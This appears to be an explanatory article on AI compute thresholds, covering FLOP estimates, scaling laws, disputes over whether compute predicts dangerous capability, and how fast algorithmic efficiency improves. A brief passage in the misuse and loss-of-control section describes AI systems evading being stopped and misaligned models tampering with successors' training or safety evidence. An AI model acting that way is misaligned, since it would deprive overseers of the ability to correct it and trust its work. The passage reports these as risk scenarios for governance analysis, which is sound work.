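# How much compute does an AI system need to cause catastrophic harm, and why experts disagree about thresholds

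## What do compute, capability and risk thresholds measure?

An AI model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers train a model by starting with arbitrary parameter values and having computers adjust them repeatedly until the model predicts a large body of text and other data well. Since about 2010, the most dependable way to make models more capable has been to train them with more parameters and more data, which takes more computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the growth in the computation used to train notable models at about four times a year.

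More capable models can do more harm, so legislators, treaty drafters and AI companies have set thresholds above which a developer must report, test or guard a model or, in some proposals, not build it at all. Some thresholds are based on computation, others on what a model can do in tests, and a few on the probability and size of the harm. These three quantities are only loosely related, and people who argue about "the" dangerous level of AI often shift from one to another.

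### Counting operations

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to produce a model, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

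For language models of the usual design, two numbers are enough for an estimate of the total:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes two, because the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds up the results. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Training a model with 10^11 parameters (a hundred billion) on 10^13 tokens (ten trillion) therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

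The hardware this requires can be estimated using Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020 with a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Heim and Koessler estimate that one A100 running for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations, or 2.7 × 10^19 a day. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory and from other chips. The share of the rated speed achieved varies from run to run, but assuming 40%, the example takes about 560,000 chip-days, or 10,000 A100s running for eight weeks.

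Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N counts only those. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, puts the figure at 3 × 10^24.

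There is more agreement on how to calculate training compute than on which operations to include. Developers follow the main training run, called pre-training, with post-training. This includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the known relationships between compute and performance are based on it, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute used (14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model). The European Union's AI Act, in one of its recitals, and California's law on frontier models count both stages. In 2024 the choice made little difference to a model's total, but it matters more now that developers plan large reinforcement-learning runs.

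Run-time compute, or inference compute, is what a finished model uses when it works on a task. Inference has no backward pass, so it takes about 2N operations per token. The example model uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token and would have to process 3 × 10^13 tokens, three times its training data, to use as much compute as its training did. A single answer therefore takes little compute, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can, over its life, use several orders of magnitude more compute than training did, according to the law-journal article.

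Effective compute is the training compute a model would have needed to reach the same performance with older algorithms. If new algorithms reach a given performance with a third of the operations, a training run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP counts as 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risk, uses the same multiplication, counting three times the compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency as a ninefold "effective scaleup". The multiplier can depend on how a developer measures performance, because error in predicting text falls smoothly as compute grows, while exam scores may jump. Heim and Koessler hope for a measure standardized in the way GDP per capita is, based on an agreed set of tests. Since nobody has agreed on the tests, they advise regulators against using effective compute for now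 and leave it to companies' internal use.

### The lines on one scale

Proposed and actual compute thresholds vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of proposals for international AI agreements, lists thresholds from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of 100,000. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), an earlier review, includes a lower proposal, Miotti and Wasil's cap of 10^21 FLOP. The draft treaty against superintelligence has three thresholds: one at which monitoring of training begins, one that limits post-training of existing models, and one that no training run may exceed.

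| Training compute (FLOP) | A100 chip-days at 40% of rated speed | Lines at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 930 | Monitoring begins under the draft treaty |
| 10^23 | 9,300 | Limit on post-training in the draft treaty; Bilge's proposal |
| 10^24 | 93,000 | Ban on larger training runs in the draft treaty; proposal by Trager and others |
| 10^25 | 930,000 | EU AI Act; PauseAI's proposal |
| 10^26 | 9.3 million | California's law; a federal bill of July 2026; the US executive order of 2023, since revoked |
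| 10^27 | 93 million | Highest line among the treaty proposals |

Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations costs $7 million and one of 10^26 costs $70 million, excluding staff and preliminary experiments. They assume a 2024 rental price that they call rather optimistic. At the same price, 10^22 operations would cost $7,000 and 10^27 would cost $700 million, so rules set at the two ends of the table would affect quite different people.

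Such conversions depend heavily on the assumed utilisation, the share of their rated speed that the chips reach. The treaty's drafters estimate that 16 H100s, the generation of Nvidia chips after the A100, need around one week to perform 10^22 FLOP. That is right if the chips run at nearly their full rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or at half their rated speed in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. At 40% of the 16-bit speed, the same run takes two and a half weeks.

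### Risk, capability, compute

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish thresholds by what they measure and what they are useful for. A risk threshold limits how likely a harm may be, given how severe it is. Other industries have had such limits for decades. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. A risk threshold for AI might require that a model raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by no more than a set number of percentage points.

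A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which further safeguards become necessary. Companies' safety policies mostly use capability thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

Koessler and colleagues argue that compute thresholds should serve only as a first filter. Developers know a model's training compute before the run starts, and outsiders can check it, so it is well suited to picking out the few models that deserve a closer look. Capability tests should then trigger the main decisions, such as whether to add safeguards or pause. Risk estimates would be the ideal basis for those decisions but are too unreliable, so the paper proposes using them indirectly, to help set the capability thresholds. This involves deciding how much risk is tolerable, tracing how an ability could lead to harm, and then setting the threshold at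 the level of ability where the estimated risk, without safeguards, would exceed the limit. Koessler and colleagues complained that companies asked whether an ability could lead to disaster but mostly neglected how likely it was to do so, which can make thresholds stricter than the danger warrants.

The retreat from risk to capability to compute buys measurability, and something drops out at each step. When a rule refers to capability, everything outside the model disappears from view: how many people would misuse it, how skilled and willing they are, whether the model helps defenders as much as attackers, and how well society can absorb a blow. A model of fixed ability becomes less risky if its potential victims prepare. When the rule refers to compute, the quality of the data and of the algorithms disappears too, along with most of what post-training adds. Even the part that remains is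 uneven. Prediction error falls smoothly with compute, but particular abilities may seem to arrive all at once: early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero in arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. (Some researchers put such jumps down to all-or-nothing scoring, though with a sum or a car crash all-or-nothing may be what counts.)

Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, none of them perfectly. In a rough ranking of possible metrics, they grade training compute "medium" for its correlation with risk and "high" for ease of measurement. On the same criteria, capability tests get "medium to high" and "medium", and risk estimates get "high" and "low". These grades are their own judgement. Nobody has measured the correlation with catastrophic risk, because no AI catastrophe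 has occurred. A threshold of 10^25 operations marks where somebody should start checking models for danger. It does not show that models above it are dangerous or that models below it are safe.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The harms that people call "catastrophic" range over eight orders of magnitude, and American statutes and bills are at the low end. California's Senate Bill 53, as enacted (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), concerns a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Legislators chose the number 50, and a California Assembly committee analysis, apparently of an earlier version of the bill, uses 100.

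Federal drafts have adopted California's two figures. They appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and in the discussion draft that preceded it, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They also appear in a bill that Anthropic drafted and shared with members of Congress, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The law firm adds that the incidents leading laboratories have disclosed involved no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion.

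Forecasting studies have asked about an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, at least two thousand times the death toll California uses. In the debate over superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, the catastrophe is human extinction.

Anthropic uses two definitions of "catastrophic". Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), addressed to governments, recommends a definition in line with California's. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses the word to cover existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and explicitly leaves the statutory figures to separate compliance documents. Both definitions are defensible for their purposes, but a reader who applies a probability or a safety claim from one document to the other will draw badly wrong conclusions.

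The amount of compute needed therefore depends partly on how catastrophic harm is defined. NotPetya, a piece of malware released in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage without help from a language model. An AI system could pass the $1 billion mark by making competent attackers somewhat more capable. Extinction has no such precedent, and a system that could cause it would presumably need far greater abilities. Enough compute to cause $1 billion of damage may be far too little to cause extinction.

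### Misuse and loss of control

The answer also depends on the route to harm. In misuse, people supply the intention, the physical work and much of the skill, and the model supplies what they lack. Uplift is the difference between what these people achieve with the model and what they achieve without it. Under the Californian definition, information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form does not count. Uplift also depends on who is using the model, so Anthropic's policy has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first covers models that significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make known types of weapons. The second covers models that could help a well-funded team make novel weapons, with potential consequences on the scale of Covid-19 or worse, by providing what the team would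 otherwise have to get from one of a few hundred leading specialists. A model could cross the first threshold long before the second.

Loss of control means that a system acts outside the control of its developer or user. The system must manage every step without human help, including whatever it takes to avoid being stopped. The risk also depends on propensity, which is whether a system able to do harm is inclined to do it. Training compute measures neither ability nor propensity. Company lists of catastrophic risks usually include loss of control alongside forms of misuse. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, lists it with chemical and biological harm and cybersecurity. Some cases don't fit neatly into either category. California's law includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a person may well have started such an attack.

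An AI system acting on its own could cause catastrophic harm without extraordinary ability if people have already given it enough power. Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for misaligned systems (those with aims their developers did not intend) at a "moderate" capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, combined with heavy reliance on the system and extensive access to sensitive assets. In the near term, the company expects this to apply mostly inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The same model, with the same training compute, could meet the threshold there but not when it is used as a customer chatbot.

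## How well does training compute predict dangerous abilities?

Predicting harm from training compute takes four steps: from compute to prediction error, from error to test scores, from scores to performance on real tasks, and from that performance to harm. Each step adds uncertainty. If each quantity depends only on the one before it and every relationship is linear, the correlations multiply, so four hypothetical correlations of 0.8 would give a correlation of 0.41 between compute and harm. The real correlations differ greatly in strength, and researchers have measured the first far better than the last.

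### From compute to prediction error

During pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, −log p is 0.69 when that probability was 50% and 2.30 when it was 10%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, the loss followed a power law:

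L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

Here C₀ is a fitted constant. The relationship held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and design details such as the number of layers made little difference. Loss falls reliably as compute grows, but slowly, because the exponent is small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, and halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, about a million.

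The curve heads towards zero, which no model can reach, because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore fitted a formula with a floor to more than 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters N, and the third is the penalty for training on a limited number of tokens D. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget can reduce one penalty only by increasing the other. The total is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these into the formula makes both penalties shrink at the same rate, and the loss again depends on compute alone:

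L(C) = E + K·C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β)

Training compute predicts a model's abilities only if the developer divides it well between model size and training data, and in 2022 most developers did not. Kaplan and colleagues had advised that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher, nearly 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of data, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, which was more than seven points above Gopher, even though a compute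 threshold would treat the two models as identical.

The fitted curves also have limits. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which attempted to replicate part of Hoffmann and colleagues' work, partially reconstructed their data and disputed their reported confidence intervals. The constants in Kaplan's law depend on how the developer splits text into tokens, so losses from different laboratories are not directly comparable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats the power law as a local empirical model because different experimental set-ups can have different slopes. Within one set-up, though, compute and loss are very tightly linked, and a developer can use small runs to estimate the loss of a large one before paying for it.

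### From prediction error to test scores

A model's danger depends on its abilities rather than its loss. Loss falls smoothly as training compute increases, but researchers have argued since 2022 about whether particular abilities follow loss as smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined emergent abilities as those absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so extrapolating from the smaller models cannot predict them. A standard example is GPT-3's sudden competence at arithmetic.

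Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps may come from the choice of metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses this argument as the "mirage" hypothesis. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a test gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, passes with probability p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the score goes from 0.1% to 3%, which looks like little progress. At 0.9 the score is 35%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. If the test gave credit for each correct digit, the score would rise steadily.

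All-or-nothing marking does not explain every sudden jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate points in their training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam. Besides accuracy, it recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the truth. Both measures can change gradually, so all-or-nothing marking could not have produced a jump in them. Yet they improved markedly only after the loss had fallen below a certain point. If this is right, abilities do depend on loss, but a developer may have to train a model past that point to learn where it is.

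This dispute matters less for setting a threshold than its intensity suggests. Even if every jump disappears under the right continuous measure, the forecaster must find that measure before the jump, which Heim and Koessler point out is itself hard. Many harmful projects also fail if any one step fails. If an attack needs ten steps and each independently succeeds with probability p, the attacker's chance of success is p^10, which rises just as abruptly as the exam score did.

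The wider evidence on test scores is mixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) concluded instead that benchmark accuracy scales predictably with training compute and that a simple law can relate the two directly. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) helps reconcile these findings. It notes that accuracy often follows simple power laws under controlled conditions, but that post-training can shift scores substantially without any change in pre-training compute. A developer who repeats one recipe at larger scale has those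 controlled conditions, while a regulator comparing models from twenty companies does not.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts across models from many developers, as a regulator would need to make them. It fitted forecasts to the older of 38 models and checked them against the newer ones on six benchmarks. Some forecasts predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a measure of general ability, either Elo, a rating based on which of two answers people prefer, or PC-1, a single number that summarises what a model's scores on many benchmarks have in common. The table gives the typical error for the leading models, in percentage points.

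| Forecast starts from | Straight to the score | By way of Elo | By way of PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

An error of about ten points is respectable on a test where scores range from near zero to near 100, but it is less reassuring when a score of 60% might mean something quite different from one of 50%. The best forecast used release date instead of compute, which is more awkward for compute thresholds. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date works because it reflects both growth in compute and better algorithms. Compute did better than date (10.2 points of error against 14.6) when they used a single number to predict the scores of all the models, not only the leading ones. The samples were small and some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the exact ranking of the methods may not hold up.

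Pimpale and colleagues also adjusted their compute figures, replacing each model's raw FLOP count with the smallest amount of compute that would have given the same loss. Developers often train a small model on more data than the Hoffmann formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards, and this makes its raw count higher than its ability would suggest. Legal thresholds use the raw count, which probably predicts ability somewhat less accurately than the errors in the table suggest.

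Average performance across many tasks is also easier to predict than a particular ability, including a dangerous one. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by David Owen, which found that compute predicted aggregate performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, but not performance on individual tasks.

### From test scores to real work and real harm

Scaling laws predict benchmark scores at most, and the evidence about what those scores measure consists mostly of reasons for doubt. Pimpale and colleagues chose three benchmarks that resemble real work: SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model fixes software bugs; Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises; and RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research engineering. They wanted difficult tasks with solutions that were easy to check. But much real work, including harmful work, has no automatic check and takes place in surroundings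 that nobody has prepared for the model.

The same model, with the same training compute, can also earn very different scores depending on its scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores of 54% with simple scaffolds and 87% with the best ones, and they warned that both figures could be too low because their method ignored new ways of using run-time compute. Their uncertainty was greatest for RE-Bench. They expected models to match the human expert baseline around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be much help in deciding which year's training runs need guarding.

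Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. Heim and Koessler observe that companies can choose which evaluations to run or prepare a model specifically for a test, and that small changes in a question's wording can produce large differences in the answers. Preparing a model for a test may raise its score without making it better at the real task.

Whether a dangerous ability leads to harm depends largely on people and circumstances that no model test includes. Some harmful effects do grow with scale. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) cites evidence that larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more of their training data, which can expose private information. But these effects appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, so they give no reason to set a threshold at that level. Safety training can also make a model much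 less dangerous while barely changing its training compute. Greater ability even reduces some risks, because a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes. Heim and Koessler think it is not yet possible to say whether this outweighs the risk that people will rely more heavily on more capable models. The most direct evidence on misuse comes from trials that measure uplift, which do not use compute as a measure at all.

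### Heim and Koessler against Hooker

Everyone in the debate accepts that compute is a poor measure of risk. Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy" and defend it only as a first filter. They argue that it is known before training starts and that cloud providers can check it without seeing the model or its data. It is also hard to evade, because using less compute with the same algorithms produces a weaker model, while a developer can deliberately get a low score on a test. Training with more compute also costs more, so the rules fall mainly on companies that can afford to comply.

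Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, disputes the ranking this filter depends on. She lists small models that beat large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best daily score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She attributes such gains to cleaner data, better post-training, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which summarizes her case for policymakers, concludes that a growing number of capable models will fall below the thresholds and face less oversight than weaker models above them.

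This evidence is weaker than it looks because parameter count doesn't measure training compute. A small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large model trained on little. Chinchilla, for example, used as much compute as a model four times its size and outperformed it. The leaderboard does show that ability per parameter was rising quickly, but we can't tell from parameter counts how much of that rise came from better methods and how much from longer training.

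Hooker's argument about forecasting is stronger. A regulator who sets a threshold today is predicting what models will be able to do several years from now, with several orders of magnitude more compute. Hooker argues that researchers are worst at this kind of extrapolation, partly because each data point requires training an expensive model, and many published scaling laws rest on fewer than a hundred data points. She grants that some abilities, such as code generation, have improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but others have been erratic. She adds that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 and not some other number.

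Heim and Koessler respond that Hooker misdescribes what the thresholds do. In the EU, a model that passes 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the provider may rebut this by showing that the model is not dangerous. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) agrees with them when a rule only requires companies to register a model. In that case, if the threshold is wrong, some companies do more paperwork than the government intended. Rules that restrict how a company may use a model would need much better justification.

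That shows that wrongly including a harmless model does little harm, but Hooker also objects that nobody will examine dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Heim and Koessler accept that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They suggest setting the threshold about an order of magnitude lower as a buffer, and doubt that such techniques will let a model skip several generations of scaling. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) casts doubt on this, since heavy use of run-time compute might make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much more capable a model can become than its training compute suggests. Lowering the threshold can account for a gain equivalent to ten times more training compute, but a gain equivalent to a thousand times more would make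 the threshold nearly useless as a filter.

Both sides also want the rules to adapt. Hooker proposes examining the top 5 to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures, including tests for the specific dangers that concern a government. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60% of median income and so moves with incomes. Heim and Koessler also discuss a moving threshold, for example one set an order of magnitude below the largest training run to date. They rule out capability tests for this first stage because nobody can run them on a model that does not yet exist. An annual index could catch a small but capable model that a compute threshold misses, but only after somebody had built it.

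### GPT-5 and the biology models

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, defends the thresholds on the grounds that frontier language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. That stopped being a safe assumption in 2025. In September, the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model released about six months earlier. This was probably because reinforcement learning after pre-training had become a way to improve models with less compute than a still larger pre-training run would need.

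This is an estimate, because OpenAI has published neither figure. If it is right, ranking by compute clearly failed, within one company and in less than a year. Compute may still have worked as a filter. Heim and Koessler already listed GPT-4 among the models that probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, so the European threshold very likely covers both of its successors. A threshold between the two would have caught the weaker model and missed the stronger one. The case therefore supports both Hooker's objection to judging ability by FLOP count and Heim and Koessler's advice to leave a generous buffer.

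Developers no longer disclose training compute for most frontier models, so Pimpale and colleagues left it out of their final forecasts. Outsiders can verify training compute only if a law gives them access to the records or a cloud provider shares them.

Specialised biology models pose a different problem. Some work on a single problem, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, and others are language models trained on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler report that the single-problem tools generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models. The 2023 US executive order tried to allow for this by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Hooker notes that one such model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of six, and many others were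 within a factor of ten of it. None of them seemed clearly more dangerous than its predecessors.

The wording also left a gap, because a developer who kept biological data below half of the training data could argue that the higher threshold applied. Hooker's example is Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model that can handle biological sequences but was not trained mainly on them.

The two sides nearly agree about biological models. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology, because research on scaling laws there is scarce and data quality matters much more. Many more people can also afford the training runs. xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, was trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a seventeenth of the European threshold. Nobody can tell from that figure whether it is more or less dangerous than a chatbot trained at the threshold, because the two models do different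 things.

### What a FLOP count can support

Among models of the same kind, built at about the same time by similar methods, a tenfold difference in training compute is good evidence of which is more capable, but a twofold difference is not, as GPT-5 and Chinchilla show. A given amount of compute also ranks a model lower as time passes. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported passing 10^25 FLOP, and of a few more that had probably passed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed it by the end of 2028, and that 81 will have passed 10^26. A fixed threshold that once covered only a few leading models would by then cover many more, including many that are no longer near the front.

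A moving threshold that covers only the top 5% of models by training compute would keep the number of models to examine manageable, but it would only show how models rank on compute, not whether they are dangerous. Regulators would still examine the top 5% in a year when every model was harmless, and they would miss most of the dangerous models in a year when half of all models were dangerous.

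## How fast does the compute needed for a given ability fall?

The cost of training a model to a fixed standard has fallen for as long as anyone has measured it. Training a program to recognise objects with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which cites these figures, attributes such falls to two causes. The number of operations chips perform per dollar doubles roughly every two years, and better methods need fewer operations. Only better methods reduce the FLOP an ability requires, and researchers' estimates of how fast methods improve differ by a factor of twenty or more.

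### Better algorithms, better data and distillation

Algorithms can improve through a new network design, a better procedure for adjusting the network's parameters, or a better split of compute between model size and data, as with Chinchilla. The largest design change in language models came in 2017, when the Transformer began to replace the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a Transformer can look back directly at every earlier token.

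Better data also lets a model learn more from each operation. In 2019 the standard open collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 open collections drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and their makers trained classifiers to predict which texts would improve a model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found a larger gain from such data than from six years of changes in model design, though they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the contribution of data lower. They cite a large comparison in which most older web collections differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, although its organisers claimed a tenfold gain for their own new collection.

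In distillation, a small model can train on a larger model's worked solutions, or on its probabilities for every possible next token. The small model learns more from each of these examples than from the single next token in a human text. The small model's FLOP count excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation can reduce the compute needed to copy an ability without reducing the compute needed to develop it for the first time.

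### From 3 to 60 times a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point. It fits scaling laws that allow for improvement over time, using more than 200 results for language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard bodies of text. It estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year (2^(12/8)), which later writers round to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers only pre-training.

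Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked from test scores instead. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so they placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale:

score = σ(α(A − D))

A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They then related ability to training compute C:

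A = k ln C + b

Here k is the ability gained from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same ability A falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The estimate of k, an average of 0.168, comes from twelve of Meta's Llama models, in three families that each used one recipe at several sizes. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

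The range around that 6 runs from 1 to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. The Llama 2 models alone give 4 times a year, and the Llama 3.1 models give 20. A low k means compute adds little ability, so better methods must account for more of the observed progress. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

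The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper measures ability by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For a given level of ability, it finds each model that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through those models to estimate how much the compute needed falls each year. Across levels, for models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted mean was 57-fold.

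Estimates of the yearly fall in compute ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, depending on the ability level. The 30,000-fold estimate came from a level first reached by Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less, according to outside estimates, and a week is too short for algorithms to improve tenfold. In the comments on the post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic attributed the result to Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1-405B, but later withdrew the claim. Excluding both models lowered the weighted mean to 44 but left the median at 16, so the median is the safer number. The post's overall estimate is a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

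Comparing two models from the Chinese company Alibaba makes the estimate more believable. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests, which implies that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of at least 40 a year. Part of the gain came from longer reasoning, and the newer model cost more to use because it wrote many more tokens per answer. But the two models' performance was already very close before post-training.

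### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. The first developer to reach an ability must find methods that work. A follower knows that the ability is attainable, can often learn how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. MIRI measured how fast followers catch up. Ho and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the rate of improvement from better methods at the frontier, and excluded distilled models because the teacher's compute would distort the result.

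That exclusion explains little of the difference, because their results barely changed when they put the distilled models back. They also tried a method close to MIRI's on their own index and got a median of about 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 400, but they considered this result unreliable. The remaining difference between 10 and 16 or 57 probably comes more from the choice of benchmarks. MIRI's index gives weight to using software tools over many steps, which almost no developers trained for in 2023, so older models look weak on it and newer ones look more efficient by comparison. The newer models also took the tests at their highest reasoning effort, which replaces some training compute with run-time compute, and developers may have tuned them to the benchmarks.

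To estimate how fast a dangerous ability will spread, the relevant figure is how fast the compute needed to catch up falls, including savings from distillation, because followers will use it. A 10- to 20-fold fall each year seems defensible, with very wide error bars. MIRI's critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold in a year for one particular level of ability, close to the 20-fold forecast in the post. Both forecasts were for 29 September 2026, but Artificial Analysis has since revised its index. The forecasts concerned a score of 65 on the old version, and the strongest closed model scored only 60 on the new one in June 2026, so they cannot be checked against the current rankings.

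Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by ten or more. It adds that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

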